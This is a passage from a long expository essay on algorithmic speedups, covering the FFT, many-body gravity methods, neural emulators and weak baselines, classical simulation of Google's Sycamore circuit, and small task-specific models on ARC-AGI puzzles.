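For more than sixty years after Cooley and Tukey, nobody found a method for the full transform whose number of steps grows more slowly than n log n, or proved that none exists. Jacques Morgenstern came close in 1973 with a proof about linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two numbers by constants and adds the results. He showed that the transform needs on the order of n log n steps if no constant is larger than 1. Ailon (2014), in *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation*, points out that this proof depends on the scale of the output. Dividing every output by √n leaves the transform essentially unchanged, but Morgenstern's argument then gives no useful lower bound.

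In a November 2026 paper, OpenAI claimed to settle how many gates a linear circuit needs to compute the transform. According to the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the paper gives a method that uses about n√(log n) gates and proves that no linear circuit can achieve a slower growth rate. In October OpenAI had published a much weaker improvement, which lowered the power of log n from 1 to about 0.9999999999999.

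As far as the published accounts show, no outside mathematicians have checked the Fourier paper. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reports that OpenAI has also written the paper's main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. That is considerable evidence, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statements match the paper's claims. For the matrix multiplication result that OpenAI released at the same time, Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* notes that the Lean proof covers a narrower statement than the manuscript does.

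OpenAI warns that an internal AI model wrote the manuscripts and that some may contain problems. It describes the collection as "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers" (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*). So far OpenAI has withdrawn only three of the 722 manuscripts in its October release, all from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Aaronson assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. The Fourier result is therefore probably right, but it has not had the scrutiny that a theorem of this importance would normally get.

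Even if it is right, the saving is small. Going from n log n to n√(log n) operations saves a factor of √(log₂ n), if the constant factors are the same. The new method would then need about 4.5 times fewer operations for a million measurements and about 5.2 times fewer for 100 million. A tenfold saving would need 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) measurements, more than any computer could store.

The new method's constant may well be larger than the FFT's. If it is more than 4.5 times as large, the new method is slower at n = 2²⁰. In the exact claim, the power of log n is slightly above one half and approaches one half as n grows. If the power were still 0.75 at n = 2²⁰, the gain would be a factor of about 2.1 before accounting for constants.

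Counting gates also leaves out the time a computer spends moving numbers between memory and processor, which often limits an FFT's speed in practice. Root.cz similarly says that practical use will depend on how efficiently the implementations run on real hardware.

The new method may also lose precision through rounding errors. Ailon proved that if no stage of a circuit can magnify relative errors by more than a factor R, the transform needs at least on the order of (n log n)/R steps. His proof also assumes limited extra memory, so it may not apply to OpenAI's circuit. If it does, R must grow at least as fast as √(log n). Growth at that rate would be slow enough that lost precision alone would not make the new method useless.

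### Gravity among many bodies

To simulate a galaxy, astronomers calculate the gravitational pull on every star, move all the stars a short distance and repeat. With n stars there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million stars means about 500 billion pairs at every step. A distant group of stars, however, pulls almost like a single body at its centre of mass.

This approximation becomes more accurate with distance. Suppose two stars of equal mass lie in the same direction, at distances of 9 and 11 units. Treating them as one body at distance 10 gives a pull about 3% too weak. If they are ten times as far away, at 99 and 101 units, the error is about 0.03%, a hundred times smaller.

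Josh Barnes and Piet Hut turned this into an algorithm in 1986. It places all the stars in a cube, divides the cube into eight smaller cubes and keeps dividing until each holds at most one star. To find the pull on a star, it starts with the largest cube and divides the cube's width by its distance from the star. If the result is below a chosen limit, θ, it treats everything in the cube as one body. Otherwise it repeats the test on each of the eight cubes inside. The number of bodies to consider per star then grows only as log n, and the total as n log n.

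The limit θ sets the trade-off between accuracy and speed. By a rough geometric estimate, if the stars are evenly spread, each one interacts with at most about 29/θ³ cubes of any one size, and a million stars need between six and seven sizes. With θ = 1, each star interacts with about 200 cubes instead of a million separate stars, a gain of about 5,000. With θ = 0.5, it interacts with about 1,560 cubes, and the gain is about 640. Halving θ cuts the error from each cube to roughly a quarter but multiplies the work by eight. Comparing only the growth rates, n² and n log n, would suggest a gain of 50,000, which is far too high because it leaves out the constant factor. At θ = 0.5, the gain reaches a million only with about 2.5 billion stars.

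The fast multipole method, which Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin published in 1987, removes the factor of log n. It describes the pull of a distant group by a short formula, whose later terms account for how the mass is spread out, instead of treating the group as a single body. It then combines the formulas for all distant groups into one formula for each small region, which applies to every star there. Only nearby stars need separate calculations. The work per star no longer depends on n, so with ten times as many stars, the speedup over the direct sum is ten times as large.

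The number of terms controls the accuracy. In the original two-dimensional version, each extra term roughly halves the largest possible error, so ten terms keep it to about one part in a thousand and twenty to about one in a million. With enough terms, the result is as accurate as a direct sum computed with rounded numbers, but the extra terms require more computation per star. For a small number of stars, this extra computation makes the direct sum faster.

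The accuracy a simulation needs depends on what it models. In a simulated galaxy, each body often represents thousands of stars or more, so small errors in the gravitational forces matter little by comparison. In a dense star cluster, close encounters between individual stars shape how the cluster evolves, so astronomers often still calculate the force between every pair.

### Why these gains come only once

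Each of the three methods uses a different regularity. Multigrid uses the smoothness that remains in the errors after a few sweeps, the FFT uses the symmetry of equal turns around a circle, and the many-body methods use the fact that details matter less with distance. The older methods repeated nearly the same calculation many times, while the newer ones do it once and reuse the result. Larger problems contain more of this repetition, so the gain grows with n.

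These savings also have a limit. A solver for Poisson's equation has to produce n³ values, so it needs at least n³ steps, and the number of steps in full multigrid already grows no faster than that. If a good multigrid solver takes 80 operations per value, no later method that calculates every value can improve on it by more than a factor of 80. The work in the fast multipole method also grows as slowly as possible, because a simulation has to move each of its n stars. The FFT was within a factor of log n of this kind of limit in 1965.

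Faster hardware has no such limit built into the problem, and it also speeds up the rest of the program. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined physics simulations that others had singled out for their speedups from better software. Even in these, roughly half of the improvement appeared to come from hardware.

Each of these methods works only on numbers that have a particular regularity. The direct Fourier transform multiplies a list of n measurements by a table of n² numbers, and the FFT can avoid most of that work because every number in the table is a power of w. If the n² numbers were unrelated, changing any one of them could change the answer, so an exact method would have to read them all. A neural network also multiplies lists by large tables, but the numbers in its tables come from training, and nobody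 has a simple rule for generating them like the one for the Fourier table.

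## Learned emulators and disputed baselines

A neural emulator is a neural network trained to predict a slow simulator's output from its inputs. It skips the simulator's calculation, whereas multigrid and the fast Fourier transform still carry out the calculations they speed up. An emulator can produce a result in a fraction of a second when the simulator needs hours or weeks. Published speed-ups for emulators range up to two billion times, but they exclude the work of building the emulator.

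### Ten emulators and a factor of two billion

Researchers build an emulator in four steps:

1. Choose a few inputs, run the simulator many times with different values for them, and store the outputs.
2. Train a network on some of these runs to reproduce the simulator's outputs.
3. Test the network on runs that it did not see during training.
4. Query the network instead of the simulator.

Kasim, Watson-Parris and colleagues did this for ten simulators from physics, astronomy and earth science in *Building high accuracy emulators for scientific simulations with deep neural architecture search* (2021). The table lists five of them. A CPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor core. The last column assumes that the three fastest simulators ran on a single core.

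| Simulator | Inputs varied | Runs | Time per run | All runs (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of galaxies | 5 | 14,000 | 5 seconds | 19 |
| X-rays from a fusion experiment | 10 | 14,000 | 20 minutes | 4,700 |
| Rock beneath an ocean plateau | 13 | 6,100 | 2 hours | 12,200 |
| Nutrients and plankton in the ocean | 6 | 410 | 144 CPU-hours | 59,000 |
| Airborne particles in the climate | 3 | 39 | 1,150 CPU-hours | 44,900 |

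The largest speed-up is for the climate model. Its emulator takes three numbers, which set how much soot enters the air, how fast rain removes it and how strongly it absorbs light. It returns twelve monthly maps of light absorption by airborne particles. Kasim and colleagues report that the emulator is 110 million times faster on a like-for-like basis, cutting 1,150 CPU-hours to about 0.04 seconds. The speed-up of over two billion is for the emulator running on a GPU, so hardware accounts for a factor of about 18.

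The emulator is also much more limited. Scientists can use the climate model to study anything its equations cover, but the emulator covers only those three numbers. Even simple interpolation between the 39 stored results would be vastly faster than running the model again, so the speed-up is little evidence for neural networks in particular. The case for using one depends on its accuracy.

Kasim and colleagues trained each network on half of the runs, used 21% to choose the network's structure and kept 29% for the final test. For the climate model, that left about 20 runs for training and 11 for testing. The emulators' outputs generally matched the simulators' closely, and their prediction error was up to 14 times lower than that of the best conventional technique. However, Kasim and colleagues ran the conventional techniques with a software library's default settings, but had tuned their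 own method on one of the ten simulators. Their method did about as well in most cases as an ordinary hand-designed network that they had tuned in the same way.

They also tested two of the emulators on a task scientists need to do, working backwards from a measurement to the conditions that produced it. They took simulated measurements, added about 1% noise and searched for the inputs that fitted best. The errors were very similar whether the search used the simulator or the emulator.

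The method has been tried only on simulators with a few single-number inputs. It is less accurate where a small change in the inputs changes the output sharply, and it can underestimate its uncertainty.

### When an emulator pays for itself

An emulator saves computation only if people use it enough to repay the cost of building it. Let N be the number of queries, m the number of simulator runs used to build the emulator, s the cost of one simulator run, e the cost of one emulator query and T the cost of training. The emulator pays for itself when

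N × s > m × s + T + N × e

A query usually takes so little compute that e hardly matters, and the condition becomes N > m + T/s. The number of queries must exceed the number of simulator runs used to build the emulator, plus the number that could have been run with the compute used for training.

The overall saving is the left side of the first formula divided by the right side. For the climate emulator, excluding training, it is about 26-fold for 1,000 queries and about 25,600-fold for a million. It reaches a millionfold only after about 39 million queries. With more queries, the overall saving approaches the published factor of 110 million but never reaches it.

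For the fusion X-rays, Kasim and colleagues wanted 200,000 samples to find out which conditions were consistent with a measurement. Collecting them takes over 22 days with the simulator and a few seconds with the emulator. But building the emulator took 14,000 simulator runs, or about a day and a half at the same rate, plus eight hours of training. Including that time, the emulator made the whole job about 12 times faster, and it would have saved time on any job that needed more than about 17,000 samples.

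An emulator that is queried only a few times can take more computation to build than it saves. For a related X-ray technique, Kasim and colleagues limited each search for the best-fitting inputs to 1,200 evaluations, less than a tenth of the 14,000 simulator runs used to build the emulator, so building one to interpret a single measurement would waste computation. It can still be worthwhile if the answer is needed quickly. A search takes about 0.8 seconds with an emulator on a GPU, fast enough to help control an experiment while it is running, compared with up to two days with the simulator on 32 processor cores.

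Reducing m lets the emulator reach a net saving in computation sooner. *Reducing the Long Tail Losses in Scientific Emulations with Active Learning* (2021) tries to do this for two of the ten simulators by choosing the most informative runs instead of random ones. It also uses one fixed network structure, because searching for a structure adds to the computation needed for training.

### Weather forecasts in daily use

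The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, now runs a neural network called AIFS alongside its physics-based model every day. AIFS learned from reconstructions of decades of past weather. Scientists had made these for other purposes by combining observations with a physics-based model, so most of the cost of this training data had already been paid.

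A single-forecast version of AIFS went into operation in February 2025. An ensemble version followed in July, producing 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble version makes forecasts over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. These figures imply that it draws about a hundredth of the power while running.

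Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid. AIFS has grid points about 31 km apart, while the physics-based ensemble has them 9 km apart, so AIFS uses about a twelfth as many. A physics-based model on the coarser grid could also take longer time steps, and might need about 40 times less computation. On that rough estimate, the energy saving at equal resolution would be about 25-fold.

But a coarser physics-based model would be less accurate, and AIFS is already more accurate than the 9 km version on most measures. In *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's yearly review, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower. Its rain and snow forecasts are about 10% better, which is like gaining half a day to a day of warning. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but it tends to make them too weak. According to ECMWF, the ensemble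 version is also worse for some conditions high in the atmosphere, including temperatures at around 16 km.

In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both versions and added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* describes the new wave forecasts for several days ahead as substantially better than the physics-based model's.

AIFS still depends on a physics-based model for its starting point. Before each forecast, ECMWF combines that model with observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, a step known as data assimilation. The thousandfold saving does not include this step, so Amdahl's law limits what the whole system can save. If assimilation used a fifth of the total energy, for example, a forecast that used no energy would reduce the total only fivefold. ECMWF also calls the physics-based system indispensable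 for fine detail and for modelling how the atmosphere interacts with the rest of the Earth.

### Fluid equations and fair baselines

ECMWF compared AIFS with its own physics-based model, one of the best in the world. Many other claims for machine learning use weaker baselines. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research on equations that describe fluids and related systems. The learned solver was faster in 76 of the 82 papers that compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method.

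McGreivy and Hakim checked each of the 76 papers against two rules. The learned solver and the standard method should be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method should be efficient for the problem. Sixty papers, or 79%, broke at least one rule. Another two may have, and 14 appeared to use a strong baseline.

Researchers often break the accuracy rule by training a network on the output of a very precise solver, then comparing the network's speed with that of the same solver at full precision. By that standard, simply running the solver on a coarser grid would also count as a speedup of orders of magnitude.

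The largest claimed speed-ups were the least reliable. Eleven of the 76 papers reported a speed-up of at least 1,000 times as their main result, and all eleven broke the accuracy rule. Only three of the 14 papers with strong baselines had a numerical speed-up as their main result, and these ranged from 2 to 5 times.

McGreivy and Hakim also used stronger baselines to rerun the comparisons from ten papers. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. The table shows six of the ten.

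| Equation | Published result | With a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, another solver | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of flow | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, another solver | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
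| Two-dimensional Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The first row comes from the most-cited paper in the review, which used a standard solver on a grid of 64 by 64 points as its baseline. McGreivy and Hakim matched the learned solver's accuracy with a different standard method on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The learned solver was still faster, but a factor of about 140 in its reported speedup came from comparing it with a more accurate calculation than its own.

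For Poisson's equation, the stronger baseline was a form of elimination, which beat multigrid and the conjugate gradient method. Elimination can be faster on a small enough grid, although the computation it needs grows more quickly with grid size, so even multigrid can be a weak baseline.

Unfavourable results also tend to go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly and are usually much slower than standard solvers. Only seven of these papers compared the networks' speed with that of a standard method. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to be faster mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed in the abstract.

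The review has limits. McGreivy and Hakim relied on their own judgment of the baselines, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt. Their reruns concentrated on highly cited papers about simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where standard methods are especially well developed. Their search ended in April 2023 and left out weather and climate, so their findings are not evidence against AIFS. The corrected speed-ups also exclude the time needed to generate training data and train the models, which would make the learned solvers look worse when used for only a few queries.

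### Simulating Google's Sycamore circuit

A baseline can be weaker still if it is an estimate of a calculation that nobody has run. In October 2019 Google announced that Sycamore, its quantum computer with 53 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), had done in 200 seconds what would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. Less than five years later, a group in China did the same task on ordinary chips in under a minute and a half. Much of the apparent speed-up, a factor of billions, came from the original estimate being too high.

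The task, called random circuit sampling, has no practical use beyond testing quantum computers. Sycamore applies 20 rounds of randomly chosen operations to its qubits and then measures them, which gives a string of 53 zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the aim is to produce a million strings with roughly the right probabilities. Noise reduced Sycamore's fidelity to about 0.2%, which means roughly that one string in 500 came from the intended circuit and the rest were random. A simulation only has to match that fidelity.

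The most direct way to simulate the circuit is to store a number for each of the 2⁵³ possible strings, about 9 quadrillion, and update them all after every operation. These numbers would not fit in the memory of Summit, the supercomputer in Google's comparison, so Google based its estimate on a method that uses less memory but repeats far more of the calculation. Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) described the classical benchmark as "a moving target", because algorithms and computers would improve.

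IBM challenged the estimate that same month in *On "quantum supremacy"*. The company pointed out that the numbers would fit on Summit's disks and estimated that the direct method would then take 2.5 days, at far higher fidelity. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) set out the plan in detail in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* but did not run it. Google stood by its figure, though several experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine (2019) thought IBM was probably right.

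Later groups mostly used tensor networks, which represent each operation in the circuit as a small table of numbers. The simulation combines these tables one after another, and a poor order produces intermediate tables too large to store. Programmers can also split the work into many independent pieces and calculate only some of them. Fidelity falls in proportion to the share left out, so a task that requires only 0.2% fidelity needs only about 0.2% of the pieces.

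*Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) timed parts of such a calculation on Alibaba's computers and estimated that the whole task would take less than 20 days on a machine like Summit. *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2021) was the first paper to report completing the task with independent samples and at least Sycamore's fidelity. The calculation took about 15 hours on 512 GPUs and reached a fidelity of 0.37%.

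Another 2021 simulation, on China's Sunway supercomputer, produced a million samples in 304 seconds, but they were correlated. Many strings shared most of their digits, so they took much less computation than independent samples like Sycamore's. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, produced three million independent samples in 86.4 seconds with 1,432 GPUs, compared with 600 seconds for Sycamore.

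| Simulation | Hardware | Time | Estimate or actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Summit | 10,000 years | estimate |
| IBM, 2019 | Summit, with disks | 2.5 days | estimate |
| Alibaba, 2020 | comparable to Summit | under 20 days | estimate from timed parts |
| Pan and colleagues, 2021 | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | run |
| Sunway, 2021 | Sunway supercomputer | 304 seconds | run, correlated samples |
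| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 seconds for 3 million samples | run |

IBM's estimate of 2.5 days is about 1.5 million times shorter than Google's estimate of 10,000 years for the same supercomputer, Summit, and nobody ran a new program to get it. IBM mainly relied on disks that Summit already had and techniques that IBM had published before Google's announcement. The factor therefore comes much more from the first estimate being too high than from later progress in algorithms. The main doubt is whether IBM's plan would have worked as well in practice, and Pan and colleagues call it unrealistic. If the plan is excluded, the best early baseline is Alibaba's estimate of 20 days, and tensor networks account for much more of the improvement.

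If IBM's figure is right, later algorithms saved far less. Summit had about 27,600 GPUs of the same model that Pan and colleagues used, so their run took about 200 times less GPU time than IBM's plan would have. Almost all of that saving came from accepting low fidelity, which let them do only about 1/256 of the calculation. The task allowed this, but IBM's method did not take advantage of it.

Zhao and colleagues then cut the GPU time by another factor of about 220. Their simulation took about 6 times fewer operations than the 2021 run, so the remaining factor of about 35 came from newer GPUs and better use of them.

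Even the sixfold reduction came with a loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues calculated many more candidate strings than they needed and kept the most probable ones. This raised their score on Google's test to match Sycamore's, although the simulation's actual fidelity was only about 0.02%. They say the trick exploits a flaw in the test and cut the computation sevenfold. Without it, the run would have taken about ten minutes, the same as Sycamore. Sycamore also used less energy, 4.3 kilowatt-hours against the simulation's 13.7.

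Estimates for newer quantum computers also use tensor networks, but they still depend heavily on how much memory the supercomputer may use. For a 67-qubit experiment that Google published in 2023, *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) gives an estimate of 10,000 years on Frontier, a newer supercomputer. The estimate falls to 12 years if the simulation can use Frontier's disks as memory. *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023), Google's paper on the experiment, notes that such figures ignore realistic limits on how fast data can move to and from the disks. *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage with 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0* (2024) puts its hardest circuit at 6.4 billion years on Frontier. Counting all of Frontier's storage as memory cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 110, but the simulation would still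 take tens of millions of years.

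## Small models built for one task

Neural emulators save computation partly by covering only a few inputs of one simulator. An AI system built for a single kind of task can make a similar saving. General models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are trained to translate, write programs and solve puzzles, and they run a very large network for each request. A small network trained for one of these tasks can use far less computation per request, but it doesn't reduce the computation that general models need.

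The two kinds of saving are easiest to compare on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to mark every cell that is filled in both halves of the grid. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs language or factual knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden puzzles.

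### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. TRM solved 44.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. DeepSeek R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, about 96,000 times as many, solved 15.8%.

TRM starts with a guess at the answer and improves it repeatedly. It stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working numbers. In each cycle, the network updates the working numbers six times, then uses them to update the answer. Each improvement step has three cycles. With up to 16 steps, the data can pass through 672 layers of calculation, although the network has only two layers, which it reuses. An ordinary network four times larger that answers in a single pass scored 21%. Adding layers to TRM made it worse on Sudoku, probably because a larger network memorises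 a small set of examples instead of finding the rule.

The training data also matter. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours and rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. The network answers every copy, and its most common answers are taken as final. Training includes the example pairs from the test puzzles themselves, though not their solutions. The rules allow this, but it means TRM needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle.

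That training makes TRM much more expensive than its size suggests. The training took about three days on four GPUs, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, puts TRM's cost at $1.76 a puzzle. A month after TRM appeared, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 a puzzle, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). CompressARC, which scores 20%, also needs more computation than its size suggests. It has just 76,000 parameters but trains from scratch on each puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a GPU.

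Training a model for the puzzles can be much cheaper, though. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde claims a score of 27.5% on the public puzzles for about $2 in total, or half a cent per puzzle. The model is a transformer, the network design behind most language models. It has 28 million parameters and trains in two hours.

### BDH-CQ and the elevenfold claim

In August 2026, Pathway, an AI company in California, announced BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that scored 29.5% at $0.0007 per puzzle (Pathway, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% at its lowest reasoning setting and cost about eleven times as much per puzzle.

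General models usually solve such puzzles by writing out their reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token requires another run of the network. BDH-CQ instead reads the example pairs into a memory of fixed size, refines a block of numbers over several rounds and produces only the final grid. Unlike TRM, it can attempt a new puzzle without further training. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the lowest of three levels of refinement lowered the score to 21% but reduced the cost by only 22%.

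The factor of eleven depends heavily on prices. Before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, the same comparison gave a factor of 57, although neither model had changed. Pathway's figure includes only GPU time at $3 an hour, while OpenAI's price presumably also has to cover staff, idle machines and profit. Engdahl and colleagues also report a cost of $0.00265 a puzzle for a setting with the same score. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be only about three times cheaper than Luna.

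The two scores may not be comparable either. BDH-CQ's score comes from the public puzzles, while ARC Prize normally ranks models on puzzles it doesn't publish. The public puzzles seem easier. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on them and 75.7% on the hidden ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes the result as independently verified. Researchers from New York University and Bielik AI reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters, but they also co-wrote the paper. Łukasz Kaiser says he replicated it too, and Pathway's announcement lists him among the company's investors and advisers. The cost comparison is weaker than the score, which is probably right.

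It also leaves out the cost of training, which Pathway has not published. After the price cut, BDH-CQ saves about $0.0073 a puzzle compared with Luna. If training cost $10,000, for example, the savings would cover it only after nearly 1.4 million puzzles.

Engdahl and colleagues tested BDH-CQ by varying one feature of a puzzle at a time. In a task that involves sorting coloured bars by height, the model made almost no mistakes with up to five bars but solved only 1 of 24 cases with eight. It failed all 120 puzzles that required moving a shape by a number of cells not shown in the examples. When a marker in the corner determined which of two rules to use, it solved 57% of the puzzles, compared with 100% when the marker made no difference. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, because Pathway trained it only on grids.

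### What general models cost on the same puzzles

General models have also become much cheaper to run on ARC-AGI-1 while keeping their other abilities. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two settings. The more expensive one generated 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, using about 57 million tokens. A year later, ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored slightly higher at about 1/390 of the cost, in a statement Willison quotes on his weblog. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives ARC Prize's verified result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026.

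| General model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (December 2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts (December 2024) | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 98% | $0.52 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about 8,800 times less than the most expensive o3 setting. It costs 50 times less than the cheaper o3 setting and scores 22 percentage points higher. The cost of scoring 76% therefore fell at least 50-fold, and the cost of scoring 87% fell at least 8,800-fold. The second factor is so much larger in large part because the expensive o3 setting used about 172 times as much computation as the cheaper one to gain 12 points.

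The o3 costs are also estimates. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a related product, and later switched to the price of a different one. The 2025 forum post listed o3's cheaper setting at $200 a puzzle, while ARC Prize now lists it at $26. The estimated saving from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro therefore falls from 400-fold to 53-fold, even though the computation is the same.

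Falling prices per token explain some of the decline, but not the step from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google charged the same price per token for both, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, and the cost per puzzle rose only about 5% while the score went from 75% to 98%. Hardware can't explain much of the decline either, since new chips rarely make a computation more than a few times cheaper in fourteen months.

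Using fewer tokens can save far more. Chollet and colleagues describe a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. A model that finds the puzzle's rule quickly skips most of the search. The saving is an algorithmic gain if better training methods made the model quicker at finding rules in general. If the developer trained the model on many similar puzzles, part of the saving comes from preparing for the test.

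OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. They conclude that its training data probably contained many ARC puzzles, perhaps by accident, but cannot say how much this raised its score.

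No published figures separate these causes, so nobody can say how much of the 8,800-fold reduction is algorithmic.

### Chess and Go

Programmers have been building systems for chess and Go for much longer. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57%, counting a draw as half a win. Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is one extra piece that a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain in both games.

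When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it had 480 purpose-built chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level result while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about 10,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, and the two programs did different amounts of work on each position, so 10,000 is only a rough guide to the algorithmic gain. Stockfish, one of today's strongest engines, can beat any human while running on a laptop. It evaluates positions with a small neural network designed to run fast on ordinary processors.

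The largest well-documented saving in Go is in the computation used for training. KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019, learns by playing against itself. It overtook ELF OpenGo, a similar program from Facebook, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. Wu estimated the saving at about 50-fold.

He also measured how much slower training became without each of his main techniques. Four of them don't depend on the rules of Go, and together they made training about 3.6 times faster. One of these saves time by searching most moves only briefly and a random selection more deeply. Techniques specific to Go, such as training the network to predict which player will control each point at the end of the game, contributed another factor of about 2.6. The remaining factor of about five came from other differences between the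 two programs. KataGo can play only Go, but developers of other self-playing systems could reuse the four general techniques.

### Testing whether a saving is general

To test whether a system is efficient beyond the tasks it was built for, a researcher can give it other tasks and compare the compute needed to reach equal accuracy, including any compute used for retraining.

TRM does badly on this test. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles, and the version that did best on Sudoku (87.4%) solved none of the mazes. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 a puzzle. The best purpose-built system in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, though on a different hidden set.

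General models don't automatically pass either. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, as well as 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved levels of these games in fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline. Developers may have trained these newer models on similar games, so this progress could be partly specific to the test. But these models also write software and answer questions, which TRM and BDH-CQ cannot do.

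BDH-CQ has not yet been tested this way. Pathway plans to test it on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics, and to build a language model with the same design. It says early versions with up to 600 billion parameters improve with size much as transformers do, but it has not published their scores or costs. If such a model matched a general model's accuracy on language and programming with a tenth of the computation, Pathway would have shown a tenfold algorithmic gain for general AI.

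## Why a gain on one problem rarely reaches another

Algorithms for different problems improve at very different rates. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, about half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while a minority improved much faster than hardware. If gains on one problem carried over easily to others, the families would have improved more evenly.

Gains were uneven partly because some algorithms had little room to improve. In 19% of the families, even the first algorithm took on the order of n log n steps or fewer. Another 31% had plenty of room because they started with exponential growth, where each item added to the input multiplies the work. But only 14% of all families made gains as large as those that come from eliminating exponential growth, so more than half of the families that started with it probably still have it.

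### What the surveys measured

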